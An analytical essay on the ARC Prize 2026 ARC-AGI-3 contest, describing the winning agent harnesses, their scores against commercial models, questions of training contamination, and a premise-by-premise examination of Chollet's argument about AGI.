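Tufa Labs won again, with a program called The Duck. ARC Prize calls it a "spiritual successor" to StochasticGoose, but the method is very different. A language model, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a network), plays each game by writing short Python programs, running them and reading the results. It can view the board as a picture, as a grid of characters, or through a tool that picks out regions and zooms in on them, and it switches between these as needed. When the conversation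 gets too long, The Duck deletes the oldest messages. The team attributed its success to pictures and better base models.

Reki, which came second, shows the latest screens to Google's open model Gemma-4-31B as labelled pictures each turn. The model must reply with a description of what changed, a short plan and the next one to four actions, rather than write code. About every ten steps, it also updates a running summary of what it has learned. Reki also has some fixed rules for clicking. One gives priority to small shapes in rare colours, because these are often buttons. Another, a simpler form of StochasticGoose's idea, blocks clicks on a type of object for the rest of the level if clicking on it has never changed anything.

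The third prize went to Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad for forge, which is similar to Reki but has more parts. It can generate several candidate actions and have a second component choose one, and it can restrict the model to safe or reversible moves when the model is unsure. The best run had all these extra features switched off.

Banwait gives scores of 1.21 for The Duck and 0.87 for Reki, out of 100. Perfect play on the opening levels alone would have earned about 4.8. The gap between first and second place equals the score from about four opening levels in the whole set, so it is weak evidence that writing code worked better than choosing actions from pictures. Forge's result does not yet show that extra components do harm, since they may be unable to help a model that understands very little of a game.

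The official scores for commercial models were hardly better at the time. The highest was 1.5%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.8 without tools. A model that runs on one graphics card had come close to this score using a Python interpreter.

The second milestone closed on 30 September, and the final deadline for entries was 2 November.

### The results of December 2026

Faisal reports from the results of 4 December that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came second. Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track, and Tufa Labs came second.

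Nobody scored 100%, so the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported that Chen had won "the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize", but that prize was for the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The foundation had guaranteed it to the best team because 2026 was that track's last year, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

The foundation awarded nearly $1 million in all. Chen received about $450,000 of this for top scores and papers. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the paper track for letting a model use code to search a complete record of its game, the idea behind PRO-LONG.

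The contest had also grown, with 8,466 teams submitting 98,208 entries across the two tracks for programs. In 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was the only such track, ARC Prize counted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries.

The winning score rose from 1.21 to 72.56 in about five months. Better open models must account for some of this. Banwait's entry and the one Frieder describes both used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as their base model, which is newer and much larger than the model in The Duck. But they scored 16.53 and 75.56 respectively, with the same type of GPU and the same nine hours, so the model alone can't explain the rise. Teams also had to find ways to make the model play well within the limits.

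### Banwait's entry: measure first, then guess

Banwait first adapted Prime Agent, an open harness whose self-reported score with Claude Opus 5 was 95.5 on the public games. On the hidden games, Banwait's version scored between 0.00 and 0.27. In ten games it restarted levels more than 350 times and never finished one. Banwait concluded that the model could write code well enough but couldn't identify what was on the screen.

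Banwait's next system, Sarbloh, uses an ordinary program to analyse each screen, in about 35 milliseconds, before the model receives it. The program lists the objects, follows them from one screen to the next, and works out relations such as which areas are enclosed and which cells the player can reach. It reports these as facts. It can't determine from the screen what an object is for, so it reports that as a guess, together with the quickest action that would test it.

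On 23 public games that Banwait had not used to develop the program, it reconstructed every grid correctly, but only between 6% and 50% of its guesses about the roles of objects were right. If the model had treated these guesses as facts, it could have wasted many actions on them.

Banwait graded descriptions of a screen against a prepared answer key. The new description earned 25 of 28 points, and a plain listing of cells earned 3. The description made less difference in actual games. Sarbloh scored 59.4% in a single pass through the public games with the description switched off and 63.5% with it on. Most of Sarbloh's public score evidently came from other parts of the system, such as the way it runs programs and checks their predictions as it plays.

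The score of 16.53 on the hidden games is about a quarter of that. The public games are easier, and Banwait had access to them during development. The time limit probably lowered the score as well. The run with the description switched off took 8.2 hours for 25 games, or about 20 minutes per game. At that speed, an entry would get through fewer than half of the 55 private games in the nine hours allowed.

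### The entry that scored 75.56

Frieder's system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of Kaggle, the website that hosts the contest. Everyone can see this leaderboard while the contest is running, but the games used for it are hidden. Kaggle bases the final result on a separate ranking that stays secret until the end, so the score doesn't show that this system was better than the winning one from Tufa Labs.

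The system uses a coding agent to play each game. The agent runs on the Codex software, with Qwen in place of OpenAI's models. It forms a theory about a rule of the game, tests it with a short batch of actions, and checks the result before continuing.

Short batches are a compromise. Thinking before every action would quickly use up the nine hours, but with long sequences the model could miss what happened along the way, as the same base model did with the orange bar in vc33.

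The agent keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the theories it has ruled out, and scripts it may want to reuse. In ls20, for example, it could note that the white plus turns the figure in the corner and is not an item to collect. The files survive when the conversation gets too long and the agent has to start a new one, whereas the Duck lost its oldest messages. Without a list of rejected theories, a model can easily return to the same wrong idea and use more actions on it.

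All learning during a game happens in these files and in the conversation. The system doesn't adjust the model's parameters to the test games and, unlike StochasticGoose, has no separately trained network to guide exploration.

Much of the remaining work went into fitting the model onto one GPU. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 176 billion parameters, which at the usual 16 bits each would take up 352 GB, almost four times the GPU's memory. The model consists largely of "experts", smaller networks of which only a few are active for any given word. Frieder's system leaves out some of the experts and stores the others with three bits per parameter. At three bits, even the full model would need only 66 GB. Rounding parameters this roughly makes a model worse, so the compressed version was also trained to imitate the original's answers, a process called distillation.

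The rest of the card's memory has to hold the conversations of several agents playing at the same time. The system moves part of their history to the computer's ordinary memory. It also keeps each conversation ready while the agent runs a script, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again. To speed up writing, a small model guesses the next few words, and the large one checks them all at once and keeps those that match its own predictions. The small model had been trained on recordings of the agent at work, which contain the kind of text it has to predict.

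These recordings were also used for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat decisions that led to success. This training produced one of the two kinds of model parameters in the ARC-AGI-3 entries. A version the team selected for the final evaluation played with the ordinary compressed model for six hours, then switched to the retrained one.

Frieder concludes that there is "no silver bullet" and that the score comes from many complementary choices. The gap between this entry and Banwait's partly supports that, since both teams started from the same model and one got more than four times as far. But the two systems differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show which choices mattered. Removing one component at a time and rerunning the system on hidden games would be a good way to find out.

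### Contest scores and official scores

The winning entry's score of 72.56% falls between those of GPT-6.2 Astra (70.3%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (81.2%) in the foundation's standard harness. But the contestants knew for months what kind of games to expect, so they could give their models suitable tools, tell them how to investigate and train them on recordings of play. The commercial models had no such preparation, so these scores don't show that a model on a single graphics card now learns new games about as well as the best commercial ones. The best commercial models still scored at least 97% once they could use their own memory features.

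The contest is still the better place to study what makes a system good at these games. When a commercial model improves, outsiders learn little about why. Contest winners have to publish their programs, so other researchers can change one part and measure the effect, at least on the public games. But companies that release models for anyone to use don't have to release the training data, so contestants may not know whether the model they built on was already trained on similar games.

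A contest can also test harnesses on games that the harnesses' developers have never seen. Most of the near-perfect scores for harnesses with commercial models come from the 25 public games. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* calls the private games the "decisive test" of whether its tools work for new games or have adapted to the public ones. Banwait's results show how much scores can differ between public and private games, and forge's author also found that results on the public games did not predict leaderboard scores well.

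Contestants can still gradually tune their programs to the hidden games a little, because each entry gets a score and teams can keep whatever changes raise it. In 2026, teams submitted an average of about twelve entries each. The separate final ranking is meant to limit this advantage.

The hardware limits make entries inexpensive to run. Even at $5 an hour to rent a suitable graphics card, the nine hours allowed would cost $45. That is less than the fee for one human participant in San Francisco, and it buys a run of a program that plays unfamiliar games of this kind fairly well. By comparison, ARC Prize paid about $26,000 to test GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness, where it scored 62.7%. The $45 excludes the contestants' months of work and the much larger cost of training the base model.

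The limits also exclude any model that needs a room full of computers, however good it is, so a contest can't show how far AI has come. The official tests are the only source for that.

It is unclear how much of the contestants' progress would carry over to other tasks. Tufa Labs and Chen came first or second in both tracks, which may mean that their methods are quite general or that they were strong enough to build a specialised system for each track. Frieder's entries shared a model and the Codex software but worked differently. In the one for grid puzzles, agents wrote and tested transformation programs in separate workspaces while another agent revised their answers. The one for games worked with theories, actions and notes. Since the winning programs are open source, researchers could test how well one carries over by running it unchanged on interactive tasks unrelated to ARC-AGI.

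## Chollet's argument about AGI, premise by premise

In posts on X at the launch, which The Decoder summarised, Chollet argued that the "general" in AGI means able to solve any new task independently, not trained for a wide range of tasks. A program that plays these games well but needs rebuilding for any other kind of task is not general in this sense. Ordinary people can solve the games without instructions or tools, so he saw no reason why an AGI should need hand-crafted prompts or other special help.

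Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An AGI can learn any new task that people can learn, about as efficiently as they do and without help designed for that task.
2. Ordinary people can learn the ARC-AGI-3 games without help.
3. So an AGI could learn the games without help.
4. Today's AI systems can't.
5. So today's AI systems are not AGI.

The conclusion follows if steps 1, 2 and 4 are true. In March 2026, when every model the foundation tested scored below 1%, this was a strong argument against people who thought AGI had already arrived. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* mentions two prominent ones, the physicist who invented the term AGI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

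Chollet saw only two possible positions. One is that AGI is possible, and a true AGI will eventually solve the games because people can. The other is that AI is an automation tool that will always need human help with each new task. But a system could also handle many new tasks alone and still need help with others, which is roughly how the foundation now sees GPT-6 Astra. Astra nearly solved the games in one setup, but the foundation doesn't consider it AGI.

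### What a perfect score would show

In Chollet's argument, solving the games is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Similarly, someone who can't read an eye chart shouldn't drive, but reading it doesn't show that they can steer or park.

Some of the programs that solve the older grid puzzles are clearly not AGI. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. That score would have been close to the best contest scores in 2025.

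The foundation warned against reading too much into high scores well before any model came close to one on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), a summary of his talk, says that a high score on these benchmarks does not show that a system is an AGI, and that they are meant to measure incremental progress towards it.

At the launch, Chollet and Knoop nevertheless expected that solving ARC-AGI-3 would be significant. According to Semafor, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Semafor went further in its headline, promising a test that "will warn when AGI arrives".

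Knoop gave a more specific forecast in a launch-day interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). He argued that the earlier benchmarks had revealed new abilities before those abilities became useful in business. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose when reasoning models appeared, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose when models became good coding agents in late 2025. He said rising scores on ARC-AGI-3 would probably mean that agents could work effectively in open-ended domains they hadn't seen before.

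Knoop also said the foundation was already working on ARC-AGI-4 and had plans for ARC-AGI-5, so it evidently expected to find more gaps between people and AI after ARC-AGI-3.

### Is efficient learning the right definition?

Step 1 depends on how ARC Prize defines AGI. The foundation contrasts its definition with what it calls the consensus definition, "a system that can automate the majority of economically valuable work". It considers the consensus definition a useful goal but a bad measure of intelligence, because developers can "buy" skill with enough training data.

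Suppose a company trains a program on ten million tax returns, and the program then prepares returns better than most accountants. If parliament rewrites the tax code, an accountant can read the new law and adapt, but the program may need another few million examples. By the foundation's definition, the program had little intelligence even before the law changed, when it was doing very well by the economic definition.

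In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025), Kamradt made a related point about Pokémon, a video game that several companies have used to demonstrate their models. He argued that the models had already been trained on Pokémon material. When a model makes progress in a game covered by its training data, nobody can cleanly separate what it learned while playing from what it learned in training.

The economic definition is still better for some purposes. A government estimating how many jobs AI could replace needs to know what AI can do, however it learned to do it. The foundation's definition is more useful for predicting how a system will cope with a problem nobody prepared it for. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may be using different definitions.

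The benchmark also measures only part of what the foundation's definition covers. In Chollet's formal version, intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what a system knows from the start, experience is what it has encountered since, and generalisation difficulty is how different a new task is from anything it has encountered. The benchmark's score counts experience only from the start of a game.

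Counting practice can make a big difference to measured efficiency. Suppose a company lets a model practise on a million similar games, taking 500 actions in each. The model then finishes a new game in 300 actions, while a person needs 600. If only the new game counts, the model is twice as efficient. But it practised for 500 million actions, or about 3.7 million for each of the 135 games in the benchmark. The person has also practised, through years of handling objects and perhaps playing video games, and there is no agreed way to convert one kind of experience into the other.

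"As efficiently as a human" could also refer to money. Knoop pointed out that an AGI would not be economically useful if each prompt cost $50 million and replaced an hour of human work. Astra used actions more efficiently than people did, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, which is at least five times what the foundation paid its human participants per finished game.

The foundation had another reason to think that the models of early 2026 were not AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models work well only in domains they know enough about and where answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning is "not bound by domain knowledge". That claim about humans is too strong, because someone who has never studied chemistry can't reason well about a chemical reaction, and participants in the game studies often relied on their experience of other games. The difference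 between people and models is one of degree, though it may have been large for the models available in March.

### Which people, and under what conditions?

ARC Prize required every game to be solvable by people with no prior training, and at least two people finished each game. Step 2 is therefore true in the sense that some people can solve each game. But fewer than half of the recorded attempts at the public games succeeded, and no single person is known to have finished all the games.

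This leaves two ways to read "any new task that people can learn". An AGI might have to learn everything that at least some ordinary people can learn, or only about as much as a typical person can. The foundation uses the first, stricter standard for the benchmark. According to its technical report, a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human action efficiency on average across all the private games.

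The choice of standard matters for the scores of late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% in the standard harness falls short of the strict standard but probably meets the looser one, since OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the easier public games. A system could fail the strict standard and still play the games better than almost any individual person, and it would be strange to call such a system less general than people because of that failure.

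In an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, an ARC Prize representative said of the foundation's tests that "the average human can do these tasks". This may be true of some of the older puzzles, but the human study doesn't support it for ARC-AGI-3.

Step 4 has a similar weakness, because a low score doesn't always mean a system can't learn a game. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness in July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge raised the possibility that such low scores were "a fleeting artifact" that would disappear once models had better memory.

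That was partly right. Sol did much better when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning, but it still scored only 38.3% on the public games, so memory wasn't its only problem. Chollet's argument was sound for Sol in July, but the official score made the gap look larger than it was.

### Do the games stand for other tasks?

If an AGI can learn *any* task that people can, one such task that a system can't learn is enough to show that it isn't an AGI. The task could be a simple maze game that has nothing in common with medicine or law. Critics often object that small puzzle games are a poor model of the real world, but that is a weak objection to the argument as Chollet made it.

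Once a system solves the games, however, their similarity to other tasks matters. Astra's 99.9% would show that it can learn almost anything only if the games were a fair sample of what people learn, and they aren't. ARC Prize wrote in its post about Astra that ARC-AGI-3 has "a tightly bounded scope and format" and doesn't represent the complexity of the real world.

In March, Knoop expected success on the games to signal that agents could operate in open-ended domains. That is hard to reconcile with the foundation's point in September that the games' mechanics and goals are closed-ended. Both could be true if the abilities needed for the games carry over to open-ended work, but showing this would require evidence from outside the games.

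The evidence so far is mixed. Astra failed most of RoboQuest's simulated physical tasks, which suggests that a model can explore very well in the games but poorly elsewhere.

Recent results in mathematics suggest the opposite. Faisal reports that when the foundation presented its 2026 results, it mentioned OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. The foundation thinks this work draws on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, namely finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

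If so, these abilities are useful far beyond coloured grids. But success in mathematics and the games can also be checked exactly, since a proof is either valid or not and a level is either finished or not. The technical report's theory predicts success in domains with such a check. Success in these two is weaker evidence of ability in work such as running a company or raising a child, where there may be no clear sign of success for years.

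### Were the games new to the models?

The technical report compares a model in the official tests to a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time. The comparison holds only if the model hasn't practised on similar games. Prior practice matters to Chollet's argument only when a system succeeds, because a model that failed after long practice would be even further from AGI than one that failed without it.

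The report's standard is "developer-aware generalization", a term from Chollet's 2019 paper for handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. The tests of four models at the launch came close to meeting this condition of novelty, though three games from the trial version had been public since 2025. Anyone who trained a model after 25 March 2026 could have known what the games look like and how the foundation scores them, although the individual hidden games were still new to the model.

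A company could prepare a model for ARC-AGI-3 by first having it write thousands of small games with the same grid, the same seven actions and no stated goal, using the 25 public games as examples. The company could drop games that random play can win and games that no model finishes. The model would play each remaining game many times. The games register when a level is finished, so nobody would have to mark the attempts. The company would then train the model on the attempts that won in the fewest actions, and repeat the process with harder games.

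Games are harder to imitate than grid puzzles, because new games are hard to invent and the public ones reveal little about the mechanics of the hidden ones. A company's imitations would therefore miss many of the hidden rules. But practice could still teach habits that would help in almost any hidden game, such as trying each key once, checking whether a bar is running down, looking for two shapes that might have to match, and writing down every rule as soon as it is confirmed. People who play a lot of video games have a similar advantage.

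#### The evidence from the grid puzzles

The best evidence of such training concerns the older benchmarks. Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC-AGI's colour code.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if the model had known ARC-AGI's ten colours but not their order, its chance of matching these two numbers to the right colours by guessing would have been 1/10 × 1/9, or 1 in 90.

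Even so, Google may not have trained for the test deliberately. The public puzzles and many discussions of them have been online for years, and a model could have learned the colour code from those. The foundation believes that frontier models had been trained densely enough on this type of puzzle to weaken the test, "either incidentally or intentionally".

Chollet seems to have held a similar view of how models came to solve ARC-AGI-2. Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatic summary of one of his interviews, attributes the benchmark's saturation to "post-training RL [reinforcement learning] loops". NVARC, which won the 2025 contest, also used artificially generated puzzles, which helped a small model of 4 billion parameters reach 24%.

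This complicates Knoop's account of ARC-AGI-2 as an early sign of coding agents. The foundation has used the same rise in scores as evidence both of a new general ability and of training on similar puzzles. Both could have contributed, since reinforcement learning also made models better at programming. But if scores can rise for either reason, no one can tell from a rise alone which ability the models have gained.

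#### What is known about ARC-AGI-3

Some contestants, including Frieder, have openly trained models on play from ARC-AGI-3. The method is therefore practical, and the contest allows it.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether Anthropic, Google or OpenAI did something similar with their commercial models. In its post about Astra, the foundation doesn't discuss what OpenAI trained the model on.

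The early models' behaviour suggests that they had little or no such training. Push to Talk mentions a Google researcher who found Gemini concluding midway through an ARC-AGI-3 game that it was playing "ACTIVISION TENNIS". GPT-5.5 tentatively identified ls20 as Breakout. A model that had practised on thousands of imitations would probably have recognised the format.

A model also doesn't seem to need this training to make some progress. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released before the launch, scored 36% on the public games with Symbolica AI's harness.

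The question remains open for Astra. OpenAI had more than five months between the launch and Astra's release, and by then companies were competing on ARC-AGI-3. Astra's notes and programs show that it worked out the rules of individual games, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised solutions. But a model that had practised on many similar games would also write notes like these, and perhaps write them better.

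Companies could settle much of this by publishing whether they had trained on artificial games of this type. Researchers could also build games that test the same four abilities in a different form, such as conversations with invented characters, or with different controls that the player has to discover. A general ability to learn should still help in these new games, while habits learned from imitations would help much less.

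### Milestone or moved goalposts?

In its September post about Astra, the foundation called the result "a major milestone worth celebrating" and a step change in what frontier models can do. It wrote that Astra "clears this bar", the bar being the ability to work out how an unfamiliar world functions and reach goals in it without specific instructions. The foundation added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

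Some sceptics thought the score was mainly the result of preparation. TNW, for example, credited the harness rather than the model. Training on similar games, which is possible but unconfirmed, would be a more serious form of preparation because it could raise the score in every setup and leave no trace in the results.

Others accuse the foundation of moving the goalposts, a complaint that predates Astra's result. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, AI had largely solved the first two versions, and some readers online asked why AGI always seemed to be one version away. The planned fourth version raises the question again.

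The complaint isn't justified, because the foundation had not promised to accept a solved ARC-AGI-3 as AGI. In its March technical report, it describes the aim of the series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". Work on ARC-AGI-4 had also begun before any model scored above 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so it can't have been a reaction to Astra.

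But the foundation did withdraw its prediction that models would need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. It also lowered its estimate of what success would mean. In its launch announcement, the foundation described the benchmark as measuring the gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt in unfamiliar situations". By that description, Astra has closed the gap. After Astra's result, the foundation put more emphasis on how limited the games are, though they had been just as limited in March.

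Chollet's own views may have needed to change less. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), the summary of a talk, he wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. The foundation now sees Astra as "meaningful progress towards generalization". Both claims can be true if the progress came from later stages of training or from reasoning during the test, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra for outsiders to check.

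### Can the foundation run out of tests?

The foundation responds to the charge that it moves the goalposts by saying that each version measures whatever gap remains between people and AI, until nobody can find tasks that people can do and AI can't. In Scientific American, an ARC Prize representative called this an "observational definition" of AGI.

People can apply this definition without a complete theory of intelligence, but it depends on how good they are at finding such tasks. Designers might run out of ideas while large gaps remain, especially in abilities that take months to test. An AI system might also do almost everything better than people and still not count as AGI because it fails at one odd kind of puzzle.

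The definition also means that a low score at launch is weak evidence of how far away AGI is. The foundation builds each version around things that current models do badly, so they are bound to score low at first. How long a version lasts is more informative. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 about 15 months after its release in March 2025. Astra took just over five months to reach 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, although only in the setup that preserves its reasoning. If this continues, the foundation will have to find new gaps faster than it can build and test a benchmark.

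### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

The foundation hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will be about the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. In September the foundation said it was trying to find ways to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its greater ability to improve itself further.

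The choice follows from the foundation's view of what AI still lacks. The foundation says on its main page that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". That claim is hard to defend without qualification after the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Faisal reports the foundation's view that AI can now work through open problems exhaustively "once they are formalised", meaning once someone has stated them precisely. People would still be needed to come up with the problem, or with a new way of looking at it. But a proof of a famous conjecture can contain new ideas, so the boundary between solving and inventing is not sharp.

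A test of invention will be hard to score. In the earlier versions, the designers knew the right answer, or at least what counted as winning. If they know the answer to an invention task in advance, the test-taker only rediscovers it. If they don't, people may have to judge whether an idea is new and useful, and judges disagree. An automatic check would avoid these disagreements, but companies could use the same kind of check to train their models, as they could with the grid puzzles.

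ARC-AGI-4 may also need a different argument to connect it to AGI. Step 2 requires a task that ordinary people can do. Many people invent small things, such as a new rule for a card game or a way to fix a shelf with the wrong screws, and a benchmark made of tasks like these would fit Chollet's argument. But if ARC-AGI-4 requires invention on the level of a new scientific theory, which very few people produce, an AI system that fails it might still be able to learn everything an ordinary person can.
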